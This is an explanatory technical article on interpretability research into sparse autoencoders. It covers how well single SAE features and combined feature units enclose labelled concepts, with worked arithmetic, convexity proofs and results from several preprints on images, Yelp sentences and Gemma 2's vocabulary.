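A ν that gives the concept no weight is a bad choice because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a unit that never fires then has an error of exactly zero. Suppose the concept consists of 500 particular photographs of snow, and ν spreads its weight evenly over a large box in activation space. A random point from the box has zero probability of landing exactly on any of the 500, so ν(C) = 0. A ν made up entirely of probe inputs without snow also gives the concept no weight.

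Their mixture of real data and probes avoids this. In its general form it is

ν = αμ + (1 − α)π

where π is the distribution of the probe inputs and α is the weight that stays on real data. The error splits in the same way:

ν(C Δ θ) = αμ(C Δ θ) + (1 − α)π(C Δ θ)

The second term is never negative, so the separation error is at most the tight-enclosure error divided by α. If the tight-enclosure error is 0.01, the separation error is at most 0.0125 when α is 0.8, but could be as high as 0.05 when α is 0.2. The second bound is useless for a concept that makes up 5% of the data, because a unit that never fires also has a separation error of 0.05. If none of the probes shows the concept, a unit that never fires has a tight-enclosure error of αμ(C), so any candidate should at least have a lower error than that.

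Which of two units is better can also depend on the weight given to unseen inputs. Suppose unit 1 errs on 2% of seen inputs and 10% of unseen ones, while unit 2 errs on 5% of seen inputs and 1% of unseen ones.

| Weight on unseen inputs | Error of unit 1 | Error of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| 20% | 0.036 | 0.042 |
| 25% | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 80% | 0.084 | 0.018 |

Unit 2's error rate is 3 percentage points higher than unit 1's on seen inputs and 9 points lower on unseen ones, so its overall error is lower once unseen inputs carry more than a quarter of the weight. Unit 1 is better for sorting photographs from a single archive, while unit 2 is probably better if users can upload anything. Readers can't see this tradeoff from a published ν error, so it is better to report the two error rates separately and let readers apply their own weights.

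### Artificial probes

Zhang and colleagues made their probes in two ways. For synthetic concepts, which are clusters of points in a space with few dimensions, they computed the convex hull of the data (the smallest convex set that contains all of it) and sampled points from the gaps between the clusters. These probes have real data on several sides, so they test the unit's boundary where a small misplacement matters.

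Computing a hull is impractical for image or sentence embeddings with hundreds of dimensions. For these, the researchers first found the mean direction ū of the real activations. They measured the length of each activation and its angle to ū, and kept the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of both. A probe is then

x = ρ(cos t · ū + sin t · v)

where the length ρ and the angle t come at random from those ranges, and v is a random direction perpendicular to ū. With ρ = 10 and t = 60°, the probe lies 5 units along ū and 8.66 along v. Matching lengths and angles stops a unit from passing the test merely because the probes are abnormally large or point the wrong way.

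Finally, they kept a probe only if they could find a flat boundary with the probe on one side and all the data on the other. The hull of the data lies entirely on the data's side of such a boundary, so the probe must be outside the hull.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a probe is also outside every concept. That follows if a concept extends no further than the hull of its known examples. But in hundreds of dimensions, a new photograph of snow would usually lie outside the hull of the earlier ones too, so the check proves only that a probe is new. A better reason to label the probe "no snow" is that v is a random direction, which is unlikely to represent anything.

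These probes are also easy to reject because they are random. In 768 dimensions, the component of v along any direction perpendicular to ū is typically about 0.036. A unit that fires only when at least a fifth of the activation's length lies along its direction would need a component more than five standard deviations above the mean, which happens less than once in ten million draws. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial probes may be easier to exclude than inputs near a real concept.

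### What happens as unseen inputs gain weight

With these probes, Zhang and colleagues searched trained SAEs for the best combined unit when unseen inputs carried 0%, 20% and 80% of the weight. They kept the total number of points constant, so more probes meant fewer real examples. For comparison, they also built flat boundaries directly around each synthetic concept, without an SAE. These are the results for overlapping synthetic clusters and ReLU SAEs:

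| Unseen weight | Weighted error, constructed boundaries | Weighted error, best SAE unit | SAE unit's error on seen inputs | Unseen inputs wrongly included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0142 | 0.0235 | 0.0235 | — |
| 20% | 0.0122 | 0.0240 | 0.0274 | 1.05% |
| 80% | 0.0033 | 0.0089 | 0.0429 | about 0.04% |

The last percentage follows from the other figures. At 80% unseen weight, seen inputs contribute 0.2 × 0.0429, or 0.0086, to the weighted error. That leaves about 0.0003 for the probes.

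As the probes are given more weight, the SAE unit's weighted error falls from 0.0235 to 0.0089, but its error on real data nearly doubles. The search first excluded the probes and then, once they carried most of the weight, began to exclude examples of the concept too. Including probes when selecting units did not give a closer fit to the concept on seen data.

The constructed boundaries show that flat boundaries could have excluded the gaps more efficiently, but either the trained SAE didn't contain such boundaries or the search didn't find them.

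Results were similar on Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. At 20% unseen weight, 2.2% of the probes fell inside the selected regions. As the weight on unseen inputs rose, the error on real photographs increased from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.019 to 0.049 for Top-K SAEs. If the ten classes are about equally common, a unit that never fires would have an error of 0.1, so the Top-K error rose from about a fifth of that level to about half. On sentences from Yelp reviews, only 0.6% of the probes fell inside the regions at 20% weight, and the error on real sentences, already high at 0.170, rose only to 0.178.

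The probes for the final test were sampled independently of those used to select the units, but by the same method. A low rate of wrongly included probes therefore shows only that a unit excludes points of that kind. The researchers warn against interpreting it as robustness.

### A class the autoencoder never saw

Probes like these can reveal only false positives, because none of them shows the concept. Zhang and colleagues tested whether features also respond to a kind of example that was missing from training. They removed one Imagenette class, the tench (a freshwater fish), from the SAE's training data, then put the tench photographs back and looked for the combination of features that best matched them.

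| SAE | F1 for tench, class included in training | F1 for tench, class held out |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.98 (a single feature) | 0.80 (best combination) |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

In the held-out ReLU case, precision was 0.94 and recall 0.61, so almost everything the combined unit fired on was a tench, but it missed nearly four in ten tench. Features that the SAE had learned from other classes could pick out part of the new class but not all of it. Leaving out tench hardly affected the remaining nine classes, whose errors changed by between −0.009 and +0.012.

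This was about the most favourable case one could choose. Tench is the easiest class to separate in these embeddings, where a single flat boundary fitted with labels misclassifies about one input in 100,000. The embeddings came from DINOv3, an image model that Meta had trained separately, so only the SAE was known to have been trained without tench. The researchers also used tench labels to choose the features, whereas a person monitoring a deployed system would have to choose them before seeing any tench.

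Zhang and colleagues suggest that a drop in one concept's score, while the others hold steady, could reveal a concept missing from the SAE's training data. This might help someone who already has labels for the suspect class check whether the dictionary covers it. It is less useful for discovering a class nobody has named, because computing the score requires labels.

### Near misses and other collections

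Testing a unit on natural inputs avoids doubt about whether the inputs correspond to anything real. The most informative are near misses, which lack the concept but share much of what usually comes with it, such as sand and salt flats when the concept is snow.

Zhang and colleagues tested SAE features on all 168,964 entries in Gemma 2's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, treating "starts with a", "starts with b" and so on as 26 concepts. For each letter, they chose the feature that fired on the fewest entries while still firing on at least 70% of those starting with the letter. Depending on the letter, these features fired on 25% to 90% of the entries with the letter in second place, compared with 3% to 27% of the entries with it in neither of the first two places. Most letters are uncommon in second place, so a random sample of negatives would contain few of the entries most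 likely to cause false positives.

The vocabulary is also one of the few ambient spaces small enough to check completely, so researchers can see how a selective sample distorts a score. On a test sample with equal numbers from each group of entries, the description "contains the letter" matched the features with an F1 of 0.78. Over the whole vocabulary, its F1 was at most 0.65, because the balanced sample left out most of the entries that fit the description but not the features. Near misses therefore help researchers find errors, but they give a poor estimate of how often errors will occur unless researchers weight them back to realistic proportions.

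Testing near misses requires someone to guess what the unit might confuse with the concept, but running the unit on a different dataset does not. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and co-workers at Google looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT and found that they often shared an obvious theme. When they repeated the search in another dataset, the same neuron's top sentences often shared a different theme. They called this an interpretability illusion. Each dataset contained only some of the inputs the neuron responded to, so a reader who saw only one dataset would name the wrong concept with some confidence.

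### New text modelled on a feature's own examples

A language model can also write the probes. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used one to measure how often SAE features fail to fire on text that closely resembles their known examples. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activated a feature, the 10 strongest and 5 from across its range of activation strengths, and asked for 10 new texts of the same kind. For a feature that fires on mentions of watermelon, the new texts mentioned a sorbet recipe, a craving during pregnancy and a birthday eating contest. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

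Tian and colleagues' prompt contains no written description of the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) instead asks a language model for sentences that clearly match a description. If the feature does not activate on those sentences, either the feature or the description could be at fault. Leaving out the description avoids the second possibility. In early trials, Tian and colleagues found that adding an automatically generated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because such descriptions were often too general.

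Tian and colleagues applied the test to an SAE with a million features, trained on Gemma 2. Of the 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated measure of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. They say that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, though 82 is only about 6% of the 1,347. Some of the 82 may also have scored low by chance, since a feature that fires on 70% of such texts has a 15% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 23.

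Poor imitations could also have caused the failures, so the researchers ran a blind comparison. Judges saw a feature's known examples and one more text, without knowing where it came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. The comparison is small, with 62 failed texts and 24 genuine ones, but it suggests that poor imitations don't explain most of the failures.

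Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, so the miss rate roughly doubled. Sensitivity also fell as the number of features grew in all seven types of SAE tested. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" fails to fire when a more specific one such as "algebra" fires, because training rewards having fewer active features.

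These averages cover only a selected group of features. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens of text, and features that stopped firing when the examples were cut to short snippets. This removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs. The results mostly exclude rare features and features that depend on long contexts, both of which are plausible candidates for interesting concepts.

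Sensitivity is a form of recall, so a feature that fires on all text scores a perfect 1. The concept being recalled is whatever shared property the language model infers from the examples. A test of enclosure would need a second batch of texts that resemble the examples but lack that property, such as sentences about melons, pumpkins and watercolours. Tian and colleagues mention studying such boundaries as future work.

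### When the inputs change in kind

Research on distribution shift, where the inputs change but the question stays the same, gives more evidence on whether a fit holds outside the original data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 for 113 yes-or-no tasks. For eight of these, they had test sets that differed from the training data by using the same text in another language, names with altered spelling or formatting, or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. They compared logistic regression on the full activations with logistic regression on the few SAE features that differed most between positive and negative examples. The SAE version often did worse on the shifted data.

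They considered two explanations for the classifier's failure on shifted data. Either it relied on features that only happened to occur with the concept in the training data, or the right features failed on the new inputs. To test the first, they asked a language model to rank eight features by relevance and dropped the least relevant. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the top feature was for mentions of living rooms and the bottom one was for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 in this task and by 0.052 in a task about logical entailment. So irrelevant features explained part of the failure in these two tasks, but the researchers concluded that a third task, recognizing politicians, needed all eight features.

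The comparison is only indirect evidence about enclosure. A classifier that adds up weighted features doesn't have the same region as a combined unit. Also, if every activation halved when the text changed from English to French, the AUC would stay the same, but a unit with a fixed threshold might stop firing.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested how well single features detect whether a passage contains the answer to a question. On data like those used to select them, the best features had an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for a linear classifier on the full activations. Results varied widely on other datasets, with several features doing well on a set of equations but only a few on questions about celebrities. In some cases a feature stayed accurate where the linear classifier failed, which the paper describes as a sign of potential. But finding that feature requires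 labels from the new dataset, and with thousands of candidates, one may do well by chance.

Failure can occur even when every concept in the new input is familiar. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies new combinations of known concepts in layers that represent more concepts than they have dimensions. A small invented case shows the problem. Four concepts share a space of three dimensions, and each adds its own vector whenever it is present:

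| Concept | Vector |
|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) |
| B | (1, 0, 0) |
| C | (0, 1, 0) |
| D | (0, 0, 1) |

If each input in the data contains only one concept, a unit that fires when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.1 separates A perfectly, because the sum is 1.2 for A and at most 1 for the others. But an input with both B and C lies at (1, 1, 0), where the sum is 2, so the unit fires although A is absent.

Moving the boundary can't fix this. A equals 0.35 times B-with-C, plus 0.25 times B-with-D, plus 0.25 times C-with-D, plus 0.15 times an input with no concepts. A is therefore a weighted average of inputs that lack it, and a flat boundary with all of those inputs on one side must have A on that side too. The information needed to separate these cases is still there, however. If concepts can only add, (1, 1, 0) cannot contain A, because A would make the third number positive. Sparse coding, which looks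 for the smallest set of concepts that add up to each input, would get all of these cases right. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports the same contrast, with linear classifiers and SAEs failing on new combinations while sparse coding recovered the underlying concepts. A set of probes for snow should therefore include familiar things in unfamiliar combinations, such as a beach under a ski lift.

### Inputs that a model never meets

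One objection to this testing is that an error does no harm if it occurs only on inputs the model never receives. If nobody ever submits television static, a unit that fires on static works as well as one that doesn't.

The objection is sound for a fixed stream of inputs, as the earlier pair of units shows. Suppose 1% of inputs are of an unseen kind. Weighted by frequency, unit 1's advantage on the familiar inputs is 0.99 × 0.03, which is 33 times unit 2's advantage on the rest, 0.01 × 0.09. Unit 2 is the better choice only if an error on an unfamiliar input is more than 33 times as harmful as one on a familiar input. That could be true of an alarm for dangerous requests, but it is unlikely for a tool that sorts holiday photographs.

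But the 1% is an assumption about the future, and the share could rise as new users arrive and products spread to other languages. Anyone who wants to evade an alarm, or flood it with false positives, can also search for inputs on which it fails and send only those, making the share of unfamiliar inputs as large as they like. The objection also doesn't help a biologist who claims to have found a new class of protein, since that claim covers proteins that no one has yet put through the model.

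The objection is strongest against artificial points in activation space. A random vector with a plausible length and angle may not correspond to any picture or sentence, and if it doesn't, no user or attacker can produce it through an input. Errors at such points matter mainly when someone edits activations directly, for example to steer a model's answers, because the edit can create activations that no input produces. For a unit that will only receive unedited activations, π should give most of its weight to real near misses.

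## When one unit is not enough

If even the SAE feature that best matches "snow" makes many errors, the dictionary may lack a good boundary for snow, and a wider or better-trained SAE could help. Or the layer's activations for snow may lie among those for other things, so that no flat boundary can separate them. Zhang and colleagues prove under what conditions suitable boundaries exist, both for one ReLU feature and for combined units, which fire only when all their members do.

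### What flat boundaries can separate

The convex hull of a set contains every weighted average of its points. One ReLU feature can separate a concept from the other data exactly when the concept's hull does not touch the hull of the other data. This is because the score w·x + b of a weighted average of inputs is the same weighted average of their scores. If the score is positive on every example of the concept and zero or negative on all the other data, the same is true throughout their hulls, so the hulls cannot share a point.

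If the hulls do not touch, a flat boundary can separate them. It lies halfway between the closest pair of points, one from each hull, at right angles to the line that joins them. Neither hull can reach this boundary. If the concept's hull did, we could move a short way from its closest point towards the point where it meets the boundary, stay inside the hull, and end up closer to the other hull, which contradicts the choice of closest points. The argument requires the hulls to be closed and bounded, as they are for any finite dataset.

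Two units together can isolate a cluster that one unit cannot. For example, five clusters of data might be arranged like the five dots on a die, with one at (0, 0) and the others at the corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A single straight boundary can separate any corner cluster from the rest, but not the central one, because the centre is an average of the corners. Two units can isolate the central cluster if one fires when x₁ is above −0.5 and the other when x₁ is below 0.5, since all four corners lie outside the strip where both fire.

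If the concept consists of the four corner clusters together, no combination of ReLU features tightly encloses it. Any feature that fires at all four corners also fires at their average, so the combined unit fires on the central cluster too.

A combined unit can separate a concept exactly when no input outside the concept lies in the concept's hull. For each outside input, the closest-point construction gives a boundary that separates it from the whole hull. A unit that combines these boundaries excludes every outside input. It needs at most one feature per outside input, and usually far fewer, because one boundary can exclude many inputs.

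### How many boundaries tight enclosure takes

A combined unit's region is an overlap of half-spaces, so it is always convex. Zhang and colleagues prove that combined units can match a concept to any desired accuracy over the whole space exactly when the concept is convex wherever the ambient distribution ν puts weight. A concept with a dent can still be matched this closely if ν gives the dent no weight; otherwise, some error remains however many features the unit has.

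For a convex concept such as a disc, the fit improves with more flat boundaries. Suppose ν is uniform and m boundaries touch the disc at equal intervals, forming a regular polygon around it. The polygon's area exceeds the disc's by a fraction (m/π)·tan(π/m) − 1 of the disc's area.

| Flat boundaries | Excess area |
|---|---|
| 4 | 27% |
| 6 | 10% |
| 12 | 2.3% |
| 24 | 0.6% |

Doubling the number of boundaries cuts the excess to about a quarter. In more dimensions, progress is slower. For a convex shape K with a smooth boundary that curves everywhere, Zhang and colleagues show that some unit with at most m features satisfies

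ν(C Δ θ) ≤ ν(C Δ K) + A·m^(−2/(r−1))

once m is large enough. Here r is the number of dimensions that the concept occupies, and A is a constant that depends on K, ν and r. The term ν(C Δ K) is the error from using K in place of the concept, and it is zero if the concept itself has this kind of shape.

When r = 2, the last term shrinks as 1/m², as it does for the disc. In r dimensions, halving the term requires 2^((r−1)/2) times as many boundaries, which is twice as many in 3 dimensions and 256 times as many in 17. If a concept filled all 768 dimensions of an image embedding, the factor would be about 10¹¹⁵.

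An SAE cannot provide that many boundaries, because all the members of a unit must fire on the same input. If about 50 features fire on a typical input, a unit with many more members than that will almost never fire. For a concept in 17 dimensions, increasing the number of features from 18 to 50 shrinks the last term by only 12%.

These figures apply to round shapes. A cube in 17 dimensions has 34 flat faces, so 34 boundaries enclose it perfectly. The number of boundaries needed to enclose a real concept therefore depends on its shape and on how many dimensions it varies in, which may be far fewer than the layer has.

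Zhang and colleagues checked the rate on synthetic concepts in 4, 8 and 16 dimensions, using up to 1,024 boundaries. They rescaled each concept to a ball, spread the boundaries' directions as evenly as they could, and placed all the boundaries at the same distance from the centre, chosen to give the fewest errors on the training points. The error fell at least as fast as the formula predicts. The best units from trained SAEs improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

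In the proofs, the researcher can place every boundary freely, but a trained SAE has a fixed dictionary. The results show that suitable units can exist in a layer, but don't guarantee that training will produce them.

### Are concepts convex?

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors argued in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) that natural concepts correspond to convex regions in a space of perceived qualities. For example, if two shades count as red, any shade between them should too. One explanation is that people assign each thing to the concept with the nearest prototype. The points equally far from two prototypes form a flat border, so the region around each prototype is an overlap of half-spaces, like the region of a combined unit.

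But his space is psychological, and a network's activations may be arranged quite differently. His claim is also about natural concepts. A researcher can label any set of inputs, including "not red" or "striped or spotted", and there is little reason to expect such sets to be convex.

In 2023, Lenka Tětková and co-workers measured convexity inside deep networks in two ways. In one test, they chose points on the straight line between the activations of two inputs from the same class and checked whether the rest of the network assigned those points to that class. In the other, they linked each activation to its nearest neighbours, followed the shortest path between two members of a class, and counted how many inputs along the path belonged to that class. They found approximate convexity in models of images, text, audio, human movement and medical scans. Fine-tuning a model on the class labels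 generally increased convexity.

This is encouraging for classes that a network has learned to tell apart, but it is weaker evidence about concepts in general. If a network picks the class with the highest linear score, its class regions in the last hidden layer are convex in the straight-line sense by design, because each region is an intersection of half-spaces in which that class scores higher than another. The test with neighbours allows curved paths, so a class could pass it even if its convex hull contains many things outside the class.

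Some known concepts are curved. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence from other groups that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Suppose "day of the week" fills a ring with an inner radius of 0.9 and an outer radius of 1.1. The ring's area is 0.4π and the hole's is 0.81π. A combined unit that covers the whole ring must also cover the hole, so its F1 is at most 0.50 if ν is uniform over the disc. If no data lie in the hole, the unit could still separate the concept perfectly on real inputs.

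It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that a class is convex near the output of a classifier trained on it. That assumption is risky for a property that different classes share, such as stripes. In the earlier example of tigers, zebras, lions and cows, the convex hull of the striped animals is the line between tigers and zebras, so it would include anything else on that line, striped or not.

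### A poor dictionary or an impossible task

A researcher can check whether one boundary could have worked by trying to fit one using the labels. Zhang and colleagues used a linear support vector machine with a very large penalty for errors, and raised the penalty up to three times if errors remained. If the final boundary makes no errors on the data, the two hulls are separate.

On Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes, linear boundaries fitted in this way had an F1 of about 0.998. The best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 for Top-K SAEs and 0.752 for ReLU SAEs. The layer's geometry allowed nearly perfect linear separation, so most of the SAEs' shortfall came from the dictionaries or from the search for features. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAEs because they learned without labels and because Zhang and colleagues scored the linear boundaries on the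 same photographs they had fitted them to.

Scoring a boundary on the data used to fit it can be badly misleading when there are few examples. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly separate almost any 769 points into two classes, even if the labels are random. Imagenette has well over ten thousand photographs, so this cannot explain the whole result, but a researcher with a few hundred labelled inputs should score the boundary on inputs that were not used to fit it.

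Language models show a similar gap. In Gemma 2, a linear classifier identified the first letter of vocabulary entries with 95.8% accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues found no single feature in 36 SAEs that matched a letter exactly.

If no single boundary works, the researcher can check whether other data lie inside the concept's convex hull. An input lies inside the hull if it equals a weighted average of the concept's examples, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Standard optimisation software can find such weights if they exist.

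| Labelled flat boundary | Other data in the concept's hull | Likely problem | Worth trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on new data | (no need to check) | The dictionary lacks this boundary | Other features or a wider SAE |
| Fails | None | One boundary is too few | A combined unit |
| Fails | Many | The concept is not convex in this layer, or overlaps with others | Several units joined by "or", a Top-K feature, or another layer |

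Joining units by "or" means counting the concept as present if any of them fires. Four features joined this way could mark the corner clusters on the die, although no combined unit can.

Finding non-examples of the concept in the hull is strong evidence against a combined unit, provided the labels are right. Finding none is much weaker evidence in its favor, because new examples of the concept can lie outside the hull, and boundaries drawn tightly around the old examples would exclude them. A better check is to build the boundaries from half of the examples and count how many of the other half fall inside them.

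### What combined units achieved

Zhang and colleagues searched trained SAEs for combinations that matched labelled concepts. These are three of their results for ReLU SAEs:

| Concept | F1, one feature | F1, combined unit | Features combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic cluster | 0.405 | 0.887 | 7 |
| Tench (photographs) | 0.446 | 0.768 | 5 |
| One-star reviews (Yelp sentences) | 0.541 | 0.590 | 3 |

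No single flat boundary can separate the synthetic cluster from its neighbours, so it is the clearest case of a combined unit overcoming a geometric limit. A single boundary fitted with labels does separate tench almost perfectly, so the additional features there make up for a boundary that the dictionary lacked. The gain for one-star reviews may be small partly because of the labels. A sentence such as "We went on a Tuesday" can come from a review with any rating, so no choice of boundaries could sort it reliably.

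The synthetic score is also a best case, because Zhang and colleagues trained each synthetic configuration with 10 random seeds and reported the best one. That is a fair way to test whether good units can exist, but someone with one SAE should expect a lower score. When the researchers averaged over the seeds, the general trends stayed the same, but even a single feature's score could vary substantially between seeds.

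Overlap between concepts limited how high combining features could raise F1. In a synthetic test that also included unseen points between the clusters, four ReLU features raised F1 from 0.710 to 0.928 for a concept that overlapped with one other. For a concept that overlapped with three others, five features raised it from 0.283 to only 0.626.

In the June 2026 version of the preprint, F1 on the two-dimensional data rose substantially as ReLU SAE dictionaries grew from 2 to 16 features per input dimension. It then levelled off, apparently because dictionaries of that width already contained most of the useful boundaries.

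### Why another feature can make things worse

Adding a feature to a combined unit can only shrink the region where the unit fires. It may remove false positives, but it can never recover a missed example. If ten features each fire on 95% of a concept's examples and their misses are independent, all ten fire together on only about 60% of them.

In one synthetic case from the June version, a unit of four features had an F1 of 0.853. When Zhang and colleagues required the search to add a fifth feature from the same SAE, F1 fell to 0.092. Even the best five-feature unit they found in any SAE at that sparsity scored 0.675. A search that may use up to five features avoids this problem because it can keep the best smaller unit.

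The same thing happened on Gemma 2's vocabulary. For each first letter, the researchers took all the features that fired on at least 70% of the entries starting with it and found the region where they all fired. This region contained less than 70% of the letter's entries in 99% of cases for ReLU SAEs and 84% for Top-K SAEs.

How many features are worth combining depends on how many fire at once. In the sparsest SAEs, F1 tended to fall as soon as a second feature was added. In less sparse ones, it usually kept rising with each added feature, or rose and then fell. On photographs and reviews, the rank correlation between L0 (the average number of features that fire per input) and the number of features in the best combination averaged between 0.76 and 0.82. If only a handful of features fire on each input, two features rarely cover the same concept.

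### Choosing the features

A dictionary of 64 features contains about 4.4 billion sets of eight, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Zhang and colleagues mostly ranked features by their individual F1 for the concept and combined the top few.

This method can miss useful partners because they look poor alone. In the earlier example on a line, two features enclosed the concept together, but neither came close to enclosing it alone. The earlier search for a third feature failed for a similar reason. A better trio was available, but the search skipped one of its members because that feature had so many false positives on its own.

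Other methods judge a feature partly by what it adds to the others. Forward selection starts with the best feature and repeatedly adds whichever one improves the current unit most. Sparse logistic regression fits a weighted sum of all the features to the labels, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and keeps the features with nonzero weights.

Zhang and colleagues compared several such methods. On small synthetic dictionaries, where they could try every combination, ranking by F1 came close to the best possible score but needed more features. On real data, ranking by F1 needed the fewest features for ReLU SAEs. For Top-K SAEs, regression needed the fewest, although ranking by F1 generally reached the highest score. They call ranking by F1 near-optimal, which is fair for the small dictionaries. On real data, they had no exhaustive search to compare it with, so every method could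 have missed a much better combination.

A larger search also finds more good scores by chance. With 64 features, there are 43,744 possible units of up to three members, so choosing and scoring them on separate data matters even more than it does for single units.

### The shapes that each architecture allows

Top-K features are not subject to the convexity limit, because competition between features can leave holes in the regions where they fire. On the die, let K be 2 and suppose three features have scores of 1, 1.5 + x₁ and 1.5 − x₁. At the centre, the last two both score 1.5, so the feature with the constant score does not fire. At each corner, one of them scores 2.5 and the other 0.5, so the constant feature ranks second and fires. It therefore fires on all four corner clusters but not on the central one, which no combination of ReLU features can do.

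To calculate whether competition helps, let P be the region where a unit's members all have positive scores, and I the part of P where at least one of them loses its place among the top K. Zhang and colleagues show that

Top-K error = error of P + share of the concept in I − share of other inputs in I

where all shares are of the total weight. Suppose P misses none of the concept but includes other inputs that make up 12% of the data. If competition removes 9 points of those false positives along with 1 point of genuine examples, the error drops to 4%. Had it removed 1 point of false positives and 9 of genuine examples, the error would have risen to 20%.

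This helps to explain why a single Top-K feature often did best. Competition has already narrowed the region where it fires, so a second feature may have few false positives left to remove, and it can fall outside the top K on some of the concept's examples. A unit with more than K members never fires. The single Top-K feature for tench already had an F1 of 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement. Combining features still helped where one feature fitted badly. For one synthetic cluster in the June version, using three Top-K features raised F1 from 0.456 to 0.965.

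Hindupur and colleagues argue more generally that an SAE's design determines which concepts it can find. They trained four types of SAE on two-dimensional clusters, some far from the origin and easy to separate from the rest with a line, others near the origin and surrounded. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features had an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster but never above 0.5 for an inner one. Top-K features can form complicated regions, but the regions that training found matched both kinds of cluster only moderately well.

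A fixed K causes a separate problem when concepts differ in complexity. In another experiment, Hindupur and colleagues generated five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The Top-K SAE captured 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded that cluster's number of dimensions. If K is large enough for the most complex concept, the SAE uses many more features than it needs on inputs from the simplest one, and the extra features may have little to do with that concept.

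Their alternative, SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), gives each feature a prototype, which is a point in activation space. It scores a feature by minus the squared distance from the input to the prototype, times a constant λ. A function called sparsemax then converts the scores into the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and most of these are zero. With scores v₁, v₂ and so on, feature i fires when

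Σⱼ max(0, vⱼ − vᵢ) < 1

so it stays active as long as its competitors are not too far ahead. On the synthetic clusters, the best SpaDE features had an F1 of 1 for the inner cluster as well as the outer one. On Imagenette, SpaDE also produced perfect features for four of the ten classes, including tench.

Clusters suit a method based on distance, and Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is best for every kind of data. They warn that its features can come to respond only to special cases of a concept. Every SpaDE region is also convex, because the difference between two squared distances changes linearly with x. One SpaDE feature can isolate the central cluster on the die, but not the four corners together.

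Some SpaDE regions are not closed. Suppose three prototypes lie on a line at −2, 0 and 2, and λ is 1. The middle feature fires between −1.25 and 1.25, a closed interval that no single ReLU feature could produce. The feature at 2 fires everywhere above 0.75, even at 200, because the activations must add up to 1 and no other prototype is closer.

Comparing the rebuilt activation with the input can reveal such a case. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes SAEs that treat concepts as directions from methods that treat them as points. An ordinary SAE adds directions in any positive amounts, so its reconstructions fill an unbounded cone. A point-based method rebuilds each input as a weighted average of points, so its reconstructions stay inside a bounded hull. If SpaDE's learned outputs match its prototypes, it rebuilds the input 200 as 2. Counting the feature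 as active only when the reconstruction error is small would therefore exclude this input and give even the outermost features a bounded region.

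## Starting from the unit and naming its concept

Researchers often start with a unit and look for a concept that describes it, rather than starting with a concept and looking for a unit. The two searches can give different results. Suppose a collection includes 100 pictures of dogs, 20 of them huskies, and a unit fires on 90 of the dogs, including every husky, and on nothing else. Its F1 is 40/110, or 0.36, for "husky" and 180/190, or 0.95, for "dog". If no other unit does better on huskies, this is the best unit for "husky", but anyone who started from the unit would call it a dog unit.

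### The two-way check

In the June 2026 version of their preprint, Zhang and colleagues turned this into a test. For a concept A, they find the unit θ* with the highest F1. They then find the concept B on their list that has the highest F1 with θ*. The two directions agree if B is A. On their synthetic clusters, the directions disagreed in 81% of cases where the best unit's F1 was between 0.2 and 0.4, and almost never where it was above 0.8. Disagreement was more common among overlapping concepts, since a neighbouring concept can easily fit the unit better.

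Part of this pattern is simple arithmetic. Suppose no two concepts on the list share any inputs, and a unit's F1 for A is above 2/3. If a is the size of the overlap, then

2a / (|A| + |θ|) > 2/3, so 3a > |A| + |θ|

and because |A| is at least a, it follows that 2a > |θ|. More than half of the unit's firings are therefore on A. Any other concept gets less than half of them, which keeps its F1 below 2/3, so the check must come out in favour of A. Among separate concepts, then, agreement at a high F1 adds nothing to the F1 itself. Overlapping concepts have no such guarantee. The unit for "dog" might fit "dog or wolf" better still.

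Agreement also depends on which candidates are on the list. If the only candidates were "husky" and "cat", the dog unit would pass the check for "husky" despite an F1 of 0.36. A failed check is more informative because it identifies a better name for the unit.

### Closure

A second check asks whether any combination of the available units could match the concept exactly. Take four pictures and three units:

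| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy street | fires | fires | fires |
| Snowy mountain | fires | fires | – |
| White beach | fires | fires | – |
| Dry street | – | fires | fires |

To test "snow", we first collect the units that fire on every snow picture, which are units 1 and 2. We then find every picture on which both fire, which gives the two snow pictures and the beach. Any combination that covers snow can use only units 1 and 2, so using both gives the smallest possible region. Because that region includes the beach, no combination of these units encloses snow exactly.

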